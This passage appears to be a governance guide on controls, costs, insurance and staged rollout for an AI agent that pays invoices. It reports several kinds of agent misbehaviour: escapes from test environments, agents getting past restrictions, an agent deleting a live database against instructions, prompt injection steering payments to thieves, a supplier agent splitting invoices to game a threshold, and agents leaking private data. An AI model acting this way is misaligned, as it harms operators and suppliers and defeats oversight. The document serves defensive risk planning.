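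In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began to offer specialist policies, through the start-up Armilla, for losses when AI performs worse than expected. Before connecting the agent to payments, the company should ask its insurer in writing whether its policy covers losses from decisions that software made without an employee's approval. It should also check that its insurance application still describes how it pays bills.

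### When suppliers have agents too

Contracts and insurance become harder to apply when the invoice agent deals with other organisations' agents. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three tiers by how much governance the agents share.

| Tier | Invoice example | Who can set and enforce rules |
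|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | The invoice agent and the company's own stock-ordering agent | The company |
| Federated governance | The invoice agent and suppliers' billing agents on one purchasing platform | The platform and its members, under agreed rules |
| Open environment | The invoice agent and unknown agents that email it | No central authority |

Controls that work in the first tier may fail in the second because neither company can change the other's agent. Suppose a supplier's billing agent learns that invoices under $10,000 get paid sooner and starts billing an $18,000 order as two $9,000 invoices. The supplier's agent has broken none of its own rules, and the gate on the buyer's invoice agent passes both invoices because it totals payments by invoice. The buyer can fix its gate by totaling payments by order. To stop the practice for every buyer, the platform would have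 to ban it and be able to remove suppliers who persist.

In an open environment, nobody can do that. Reid and colleagues consider tightly restricting what the agent may do as one option there. For the invoice agent, this could mean checking the claims in every outside agent's message against the company's own records. They expect many controls to depend on shared frameworks and public infrastructure that no single company can build. They identify who could act on each risk but don't recommend policy.

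Agent identity is one part of that infrastructure, but the law firm Hogan Lovells notes that NIST's identity project does not currently aim to cover external agents from untrusted sources, though it may later.

### Reporting incidents

Companies can learn from one another's failures only if they report them. In October 2026, after the summer's escapes from test environments, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a voluntary guide to preparing for, detecting, responding to and recovering from AI incidents. The recommended practices include coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The guide is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but may also apply to those that deploy them.

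The document defines a "control incident" as a significant action that nobody instructed the agent to take and that breaks the operator's policies or controls. Unauthorised financial transactions can qualify. Actions caused by prompt injection count as instructed, because an adversary directed them, so it is an ordinary cybersecurity incident if a hidden sentence makes the invoice agent pay a thief. A large contract that the agent signs unprompted could be a control incident. The company may not know which kind of incident occurred until it has read the logs, so one reporting procedure should cover both.

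The document also covers near-misses, such as a forbidden payment that only the last control stopped. These offer lessons without anyone losing money. But companies have reasons not to report them, since a report could help an attacker, alarm customers or provide evidence for a lawsuit.

Mandatory reporting is narrower. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents, those that cause serious harm to health, property or the environment, disrupt critical infrastructure, or breach fundamental rights. A $9,000 loss is unlikely to qualify. Orrick notes that the reports will go to the EU's AI Office when one company supplies both the general-purpose model and the system built on it. The EU's data protection law is more likely to affect the invoice company now. If the agent emails suppliers' personal details to a stranger, the company must generally notify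 the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

### What governance costs

An audit costs roughly the same whether the agent pays many bills or few. At $30,000 a year, it adds $2.50 per payment if the agent makes 12,000 payments a year, and $25 if it makes 1,200. To reduce this burden, the EU's Digital Omnibus extended simplified documentation, priority access to supervised testing and adjusted limits on fines to firms with fewer than 750 employees that also meet a financial limit. The relief doesn't help a small US firm whose largest customer demands an audit.

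Compliance can also become paperwork. A company can write an oversight policy, name a responsible person and keep six months of logs without anyone noticing that the clerks approve every payment in eight seconds. Auditors can reduce this problem by testing the controls, for instance by submitting a false change of bank details. Gunter Ollmann of the security company Cobalt argues in SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) that standards alone won't prevent abuse and that testing under attack has to develop alongside them.

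A detailed rule can lock companies into an outdated design. Nannini and colleagues report that two recent catalogues of attacks on agents came out too late for the EU's draft cybersecurity standard to reflect them. A law requiring a person to approve every payment would have seemed prudent two years ago, but it would now force companies to keep a method that performs badly in experiments. Rules about results are safer, such as a rule that an email alone must not be able to change the account a company pays. Companies could comply in different ways, and an auditor could still test whether they had. If a rule is too vague, though, small firms have to pay lawyers to find out what it means.

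Orrick attributes the postponement of the high-risk duties partly to the difficulty of producing technical standards. Systems that reach the market before the new date will have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, so providers have an incentive to launch early and then avoid major changes. That could lead a provider to delay moving an agent to a safer model. Nannini and colleagues add that it is unclear when an agent's changing behaviour amounts to a substantial modification.

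Without common rules, each customer writes its own. If a platform operator has 500 customers and each sends a different security questionnaire that takes six hours to answer, the operator spends 3,000 hours a year answering them, or $120,000 at $40 an hour. One $30,000 audit that all the customers accepted would be much cheaper. An invoice company with 20 such questionnaires would spend only $4,800, so it has little reason to buy its own audit. It is cheaper for the platform operator to pay for the audit and share the report, while the invoice company tests the few controls it sets itself.

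## Comparing the costs of different designs

A policy gate, clerks' reviews and an audit cost money every year, while the losses they prevent may never happen. A company can compare designs by putting both in one sum:

```
yearly value = labour saved
             - cost of controls
             - (chance of a serious failure that year x the loss it causes)
```

### Three invoice agents

Suppose a company receives 50,000 invoices a year and spends $6 of staff time on each, or $300,000 in total. It can choose among three agent designs. Design A has broad access and few checks. Design B has a gate and sends consequential actions to a person. Design C only drafts payments, which clerks then release. All the figures are illustrative.

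| | A: broad access | B: gate and approvals | C: drafts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of invoices handled | 95% | 85% | 60% |
| Labour saved | $285,000 | $255,000 | $180,000 |
| Cost of controls | $10,000 | $40,000 | $25,000 |
| Loss from a serious failure | $1,200,000 | $50,000 | None assigned |
| Expected loss at a 10% yearly chance | $120,000 | $5,000 | $0 |
| Yearly value | $155,000 | $210,000 | $155,000 |

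Design B costs $60,000 a year more than design A, with $30,000 in lost labour savings and $30,000 in extra controls, but it reduces the loss from a serious failure by $1.15 million. A is therefore the better choice only if the yearly chance of a serious failure is below 60,000 / 1,150,000, or about 5.2% (roughly one failure in 19 years).

A and C have the same expected value when the chance of a bad year is 10%, but few finance directors would be indifferent between them. C yields $155,000 every year, while A yields $275,000 in a good year and loses $925,000 in a bad one, which a small company might not survive.

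The results depend on some generous assumptions. B's $50,000 loss equals the gate's daily limit, so it assumes someone notices the problem within a day. If nobody noticed for twelve working days, the loss could reach $600,000 and B would be worth no more than the other two. C also carries risk, since a clerk can approve a wrong draft and the agent still reads the mailbox. C's $25,000 leaves little time for checking, because at $40 an hour, one minute on each of its 30,000 drafts costs $20,000. Three minutes would cost $60,000 and reduce C's value to about $115,000.

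The company should also subtract the cost of running the model. If that cost were $1 per invoice handled, A would be worth $107,500, B $167,500 and C $125,000, so C would overtake A.

### What the sum leaves out

The $1.2 million is the company's own loss. If A also leaked the bank details of 400 suppliers, and each spent $500 dealing with the leak, the suppliers would lose another $200,000. The company's total includes that money only if the suppliers can recover it. Sometimes nobody could recover anything because, as Reid and colleagues point out, many reasonable actions can together cause harm without any one of them being decisive. For example, hundreds of agents might each delay payments by a few days to improve their company's cash balance, and the delays might bankrupt a small supplier.

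The calculation also treats each company separately. If 1,000 companies ran Design A and failed independently, about 100 would fail each year. If they all failed because of the same flaw in a shared model or platform, there might be nine years without failures and then 1,000 at once, costing $1.2 billion. The yearly average is the same, but an insurer that could pay 100 claims might not be able to pay 1,000. Reid and colleagues add that no single operator can stop a failure from spreading through shared infrastructure, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for halting everyone's work.

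The chance of failure is also unknown. Suppose a manager thinks it is either 2% or 20%. At 2%, A is worth $251,000 and B $214,000. At 20%, A is worth $35,000 and B $205,000. If the two are equally likely, the manager should compare the designs at the average, 11%, where B is worth $66,500 more. On average value alone, A is better only if the manager is more than about 82% sure that the chance is 2%.

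### Where the commitments conflict

The conflict between evidence and privacy described earlier is harder to manage when agents work together, because they have to share information to coordinate. Reid and colleagues report that agents often reveal private information while being helpful, even when told to withhold it. For example, an invoice agent might tell one supplier that its payment is late because a larger supplier is being paid first.

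Training a model for performance can make its written reasoning harder for people to follow. Reid and colleagues cite Claude Fable 5 as an example. A company that upgrades its model could therefore get better work but find the model's explanation of that work less clear.

How much approval conflicts with speed depends on the task. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people working on 86 agents in production or pilot use and studied 20 cases in detail. About two thirds of the surveyed agents could take minutes or longer to respond, and 15 of the 20 cases could run in the background, but voice agents have to answer at the speed of conversation. An invoice due in 30 days can usually wait a few hours for a clerk's approval. But if a supplier offers 2% off a $3,200 bill for payment within ten days, missing the deadline costs $64, more than ten times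 the cost of processing the bill by hand. The approval queue should therefore put urgent bills first.

Narrow tasks are safer, but setting them up takes work. SC Media's *AI agents have forced an infrastructure rethink*, a commentary by a researcher at a security vendor, argues that teams grant broad access because doing it once is faster than working out the permissions for each use. For twenty tasks at three hours each, working out the permissions would take 60 hours and cost $2,400. That is far less than A's expected loss of $120,000 a year, but the team that saves the 60 hours may not be the one that pays for a failure.

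Strict limits can also backfire. If clerks get tired of the gate and paste 2,500 bills a year into private chatbot accounts, none of the company's controls will apply to those bills. OpenAI recommends telling people which limit blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception. The company also needs someone who can grant an exception quickly, or the explanation won't help much.

### What companies use, abandon and hide

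Official surveys find that AI adoption is growing but far from universal. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of US firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. This comes from a Census Bureau survey that about 117,000 businesses answered, a response rate of around 10%. TechInformed, citing a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, gives a later figure of just over 21% for the second quarter of 2026. Comparisons with older figures need care because the Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2026).

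The UK's Office for National Statistics found that 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI in June 2026. Only 10% of those used it extensively.

These surveys cover all kinds of AI, and there is less official data on agents. According to DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* (2026), a UK government survey of 3,500 businesses, 16% used AI and 7% of those used agents, which is about 1% of all businesses. The interviews took place in early 2025, so that figure is probably far too low now. In the consultancy McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 40% of respondents from large organisations and 22% from smaller ones say their organisations are scaling up agents.

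Few companies let agents work alone. Bain, another consultancy, surveyed 951 respondents for *Your AI Budget Is Growing. Your Returns Aren't. Here's Why* and found that 7% of companies ran fully autonomous agents, while 38% required human approval. Bain supports this caution but warns that some companies approved budgets on the assumption of full automation. In the invoice example, a company that budgeted for A but ran C would overestimate its labour savings by $105,000 a year.

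The figures on abandoned projects come from commercial surveys. CIO Dive reports that 42% of companies in a 2025 S&P Global survey on AI in general had abandoned most of their AI initiatives, up from 17% a year earlier. Cost, data privacy and security were the main obstacles. For agents, PPC Land's *KPMG finds 49% cut AI agent rollouts when costs outran value* (2026) reports that nearly half of large organisations had narrowed, delayed or paused deployments after operating costs began to exceed the benefits. Some of those decisions were probably sensible, since narrowing an agent's job can be better than cancelling it.

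How often employees use AI without permission is much harder to measure. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that workers used AI in 23% of US firms, more than the 18% that used it in a business function, and that some of this use happened without the firm formally adopting AI. The ONS found a wider gap in Britain, where 55% of workers used AI for work or education. But that figure includes the self-employed, and large firms adopt AI more often and employ more people, so there would be a gap even if nobody broke any rules. DSIT interviewed the person responsible for technology at each business and acknowledges that this can't reveal unapproved use.

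Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* that two thirds of office workers admit to secretly using banned AI tools. The survey appears to come from a software vendor, so it is weak evidence of the true rate. A company can learn more about its own staff by surveying them anonymously and also asking which approved tools are too slow or restrictive.

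### Whether better models will make limits needless

Some people expect models to become so capable that external limits are a waste of money. The case for this is stronger than it was a year ago, because the newest models resist planted instructions much better and the best agents repeat their successes far more often. A capable model can also notice problems that no rule covers, such as a sudden change in the style of a supplier's bills. If a better model reduced the yearly chance of a serious failure from 10% to 1%, A would be worth $263,000 and B $214,500.

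The arithmetic is right, but the company would need good evidence that the chance is 1%. Greater capability also doesn't give a model authority or facts it lacks. It can't determine from an email whether the company wants a new contract, or whether the ten missing boxes of paper are still on the supplier's lorry. For similar reasons, companies limit what even excellent finance directors can sign.

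There is also evidence that instructions don't reliably constrain an agent. *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* (Mahmood, 2026) describes how the software company Replit's agent deleted a live database in July 2025 despite explicit instructions not to. Models have improved much since then, but the incidents of summer 2026 involved some of the most capable ones, and their skill helped them get past restrictions. Pan and colleagues found that switching to a newer model could break a working agent, so some teams kept old models running. Their interviews date from 2025, so they are better evidence that upgrades need testing than that today's models are unreliable.

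Better models justify removing some limits. If a rule sends all unusual page layouts to a clerk because an older model misread them, the company can drop the rule once tests show that the new model reads them correctly. A cap on losses can be worth keeping even when failures are rare, because it costs little. Suppose a daily payment limit costs $2,000 a year and reduces A's possible loss by $1 million. The limit pays for itself if the yearly chance of failure is above 0.2%, or one failure in 500 years.

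### Whether limits defeat the purpose

Other people object that a restricted agent is hardly worth having. An agent is useful because it can handle cases that nobody planned for, and many of the protections prevent that. CaMeL left many more tasks unfinished in most tests. Ordinary software might then be a better choice. If a conventional program could process half the invoices for $10,000 a year, it would be worth $140,000. C would be worth only $15,000 more, and strangers can mislead it.

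This is a good argument against C, but a weaker one against B, which is worth $70,000 more than the conventional program. B's strictest limits apply to the few actions that move money or create obligations, so the agent can still read a messy bill, search for the missing order and work out what to ask the supplier.

Evidence from deployed agents suggests that agents can be useful even when their autonomy is limited. In the study by Pan and colleagues, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 16 of the 20 cases studied in detail followed a predefined workflow. Among practitioners who had evaluated alternatives, 83% preferred the agent to ordinary software or human work. Interviewed teams reported that agents taking minutes per task were still about ten times faster than people.

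That evidence has a large gap because the study covered only agents that had reached production or a pilot. It may have missed companies that gave up on an agent because the limits they placed on it made it useless. The respondents were also judging systems they had helped build, and only 39% of teams compared their agents with a non-agent alternative.

Controls can also increase the use of agents. Mahmood cites a statement by NIST's AI centre that security concerns are holding back adoption in US government agencies, and argues that better security standards would speed it up. Mahmood's employer, the America First Policy Institute, wants faster adoption, so the argument doesn't come from a wish to slow it down.

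The objection is most useful when a company applies it to one limit at a time. A rule that sends another 2% of invoices to clerks costs $6,000 a year. At a 10% chance of failure, it must reduce the possible loss by at least $60,000 to pay for itself. B's entire remaining loss is $50,000, so such a rule would not pay for itself just by reducing that loss.

### Starting narrow and widening access

A company that can't estimate the chance of failure can start with C, where mistakes cost little. Running C instead of B for three months would cost about $13,750 in lost value, and clerks would check about 7,500 drafts in that time. If they checked carefully and found no serious errors, the serious error rate would probably be below 1 in 2,500. At B's volume, that could still mean 17 serious errors a year, so the agent would still need a gate when it began paying bills. The drafts would also provide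 little evidence about deliberate attacks unless the company planted test attacks among them.

Many teams already begin this way. The teams Pan and colleagues interviewed often released agents to their own employees first, because mistakes there did less damage and experts were nearby. One agent could write reports about software faults for engineers but couldn't change the live system.

Before each expansion, OpenAI recommends documenting how the agent could fail or be abused, what could influence its decisions and which actions need approval. For the invoice agent, the stages might be:

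| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed first | What ends the stage early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts | Prepare payments for clerks | Good results on varied old bills | Clerks miss planted errors |
| Small payments | Pay up to $1,000 to established suppliers when the bill, order and delivery match | Several thousand checked drafts; blocked test attacks; a successful stop drill | A payment without a receipt |
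| Routine payments | Pay up to $10,000 within the daily limit | The same tests at the higher amount; bank statements that match the receipts | A loss above the expected limit, or an attempted action nobody can explain |

Changing bank details and accepting new contracts don't appear in any stage, because those decisions stay with people.

The company should write down the criteria before a stage begins, when nobody is under pressure to call it a success. OpenAI also prefers temporary permissions to permanent ones. If each stage expired after 90 days unless someone renewed it with new test results, the agent would return to drafting when everyone was too busy to review it. That would be inconvenient, but safer than letting the wider access continue by default.

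Staging has drawbacks besides delay. The early stages include only easy bills, so the agent may not encounter a difficult dispute or a skilled fraudster until it can already release money. The tests for advancing to the next stage should therefore include the kinds of bills that the current stage excludes.

### Why quiet months prove little

Companies are often tempted to widen access simply because nothing has gone wrong, a habit that O'Reilly calls the normalisation of deviance.

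A year without a failure is weak evidence of low risk because it is likely even when the risk is high. With a 10% yearly chance of failure, 90% of years pass without one, and so do 59% of five-year periods. To be 95% confident that the chance is below the 5.2% at which A beats B, a company would need about 56 years without a failure.

After one quiet year, the manager who was torn between 2% and 20% should lower the average estimate only slightly, from 11% to about 10%. It would take eight quiet years to get it below 5.2%, and by then the company would have changed its model, tools and suppliers so many times that the record from the earlier years would be about a different system.

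Failures can also go unnoticed. Anthropic missed the January incident when it first searched its test records, and an accounts department could have paid a forged bill months ago without knowing it.

Tests that the system could have failed are better evidence than the passage of time. A company can learn more about its controls by planting 20 false bills in a month than by waiting a year. It should also look at near-misses, which may mean that all but one of its checks failed. Before counting a month as uneventful, the company should confirm that the bank comparison ran and that the clerks found the planted bills, because clerks who missed those may have missed other false bills too.
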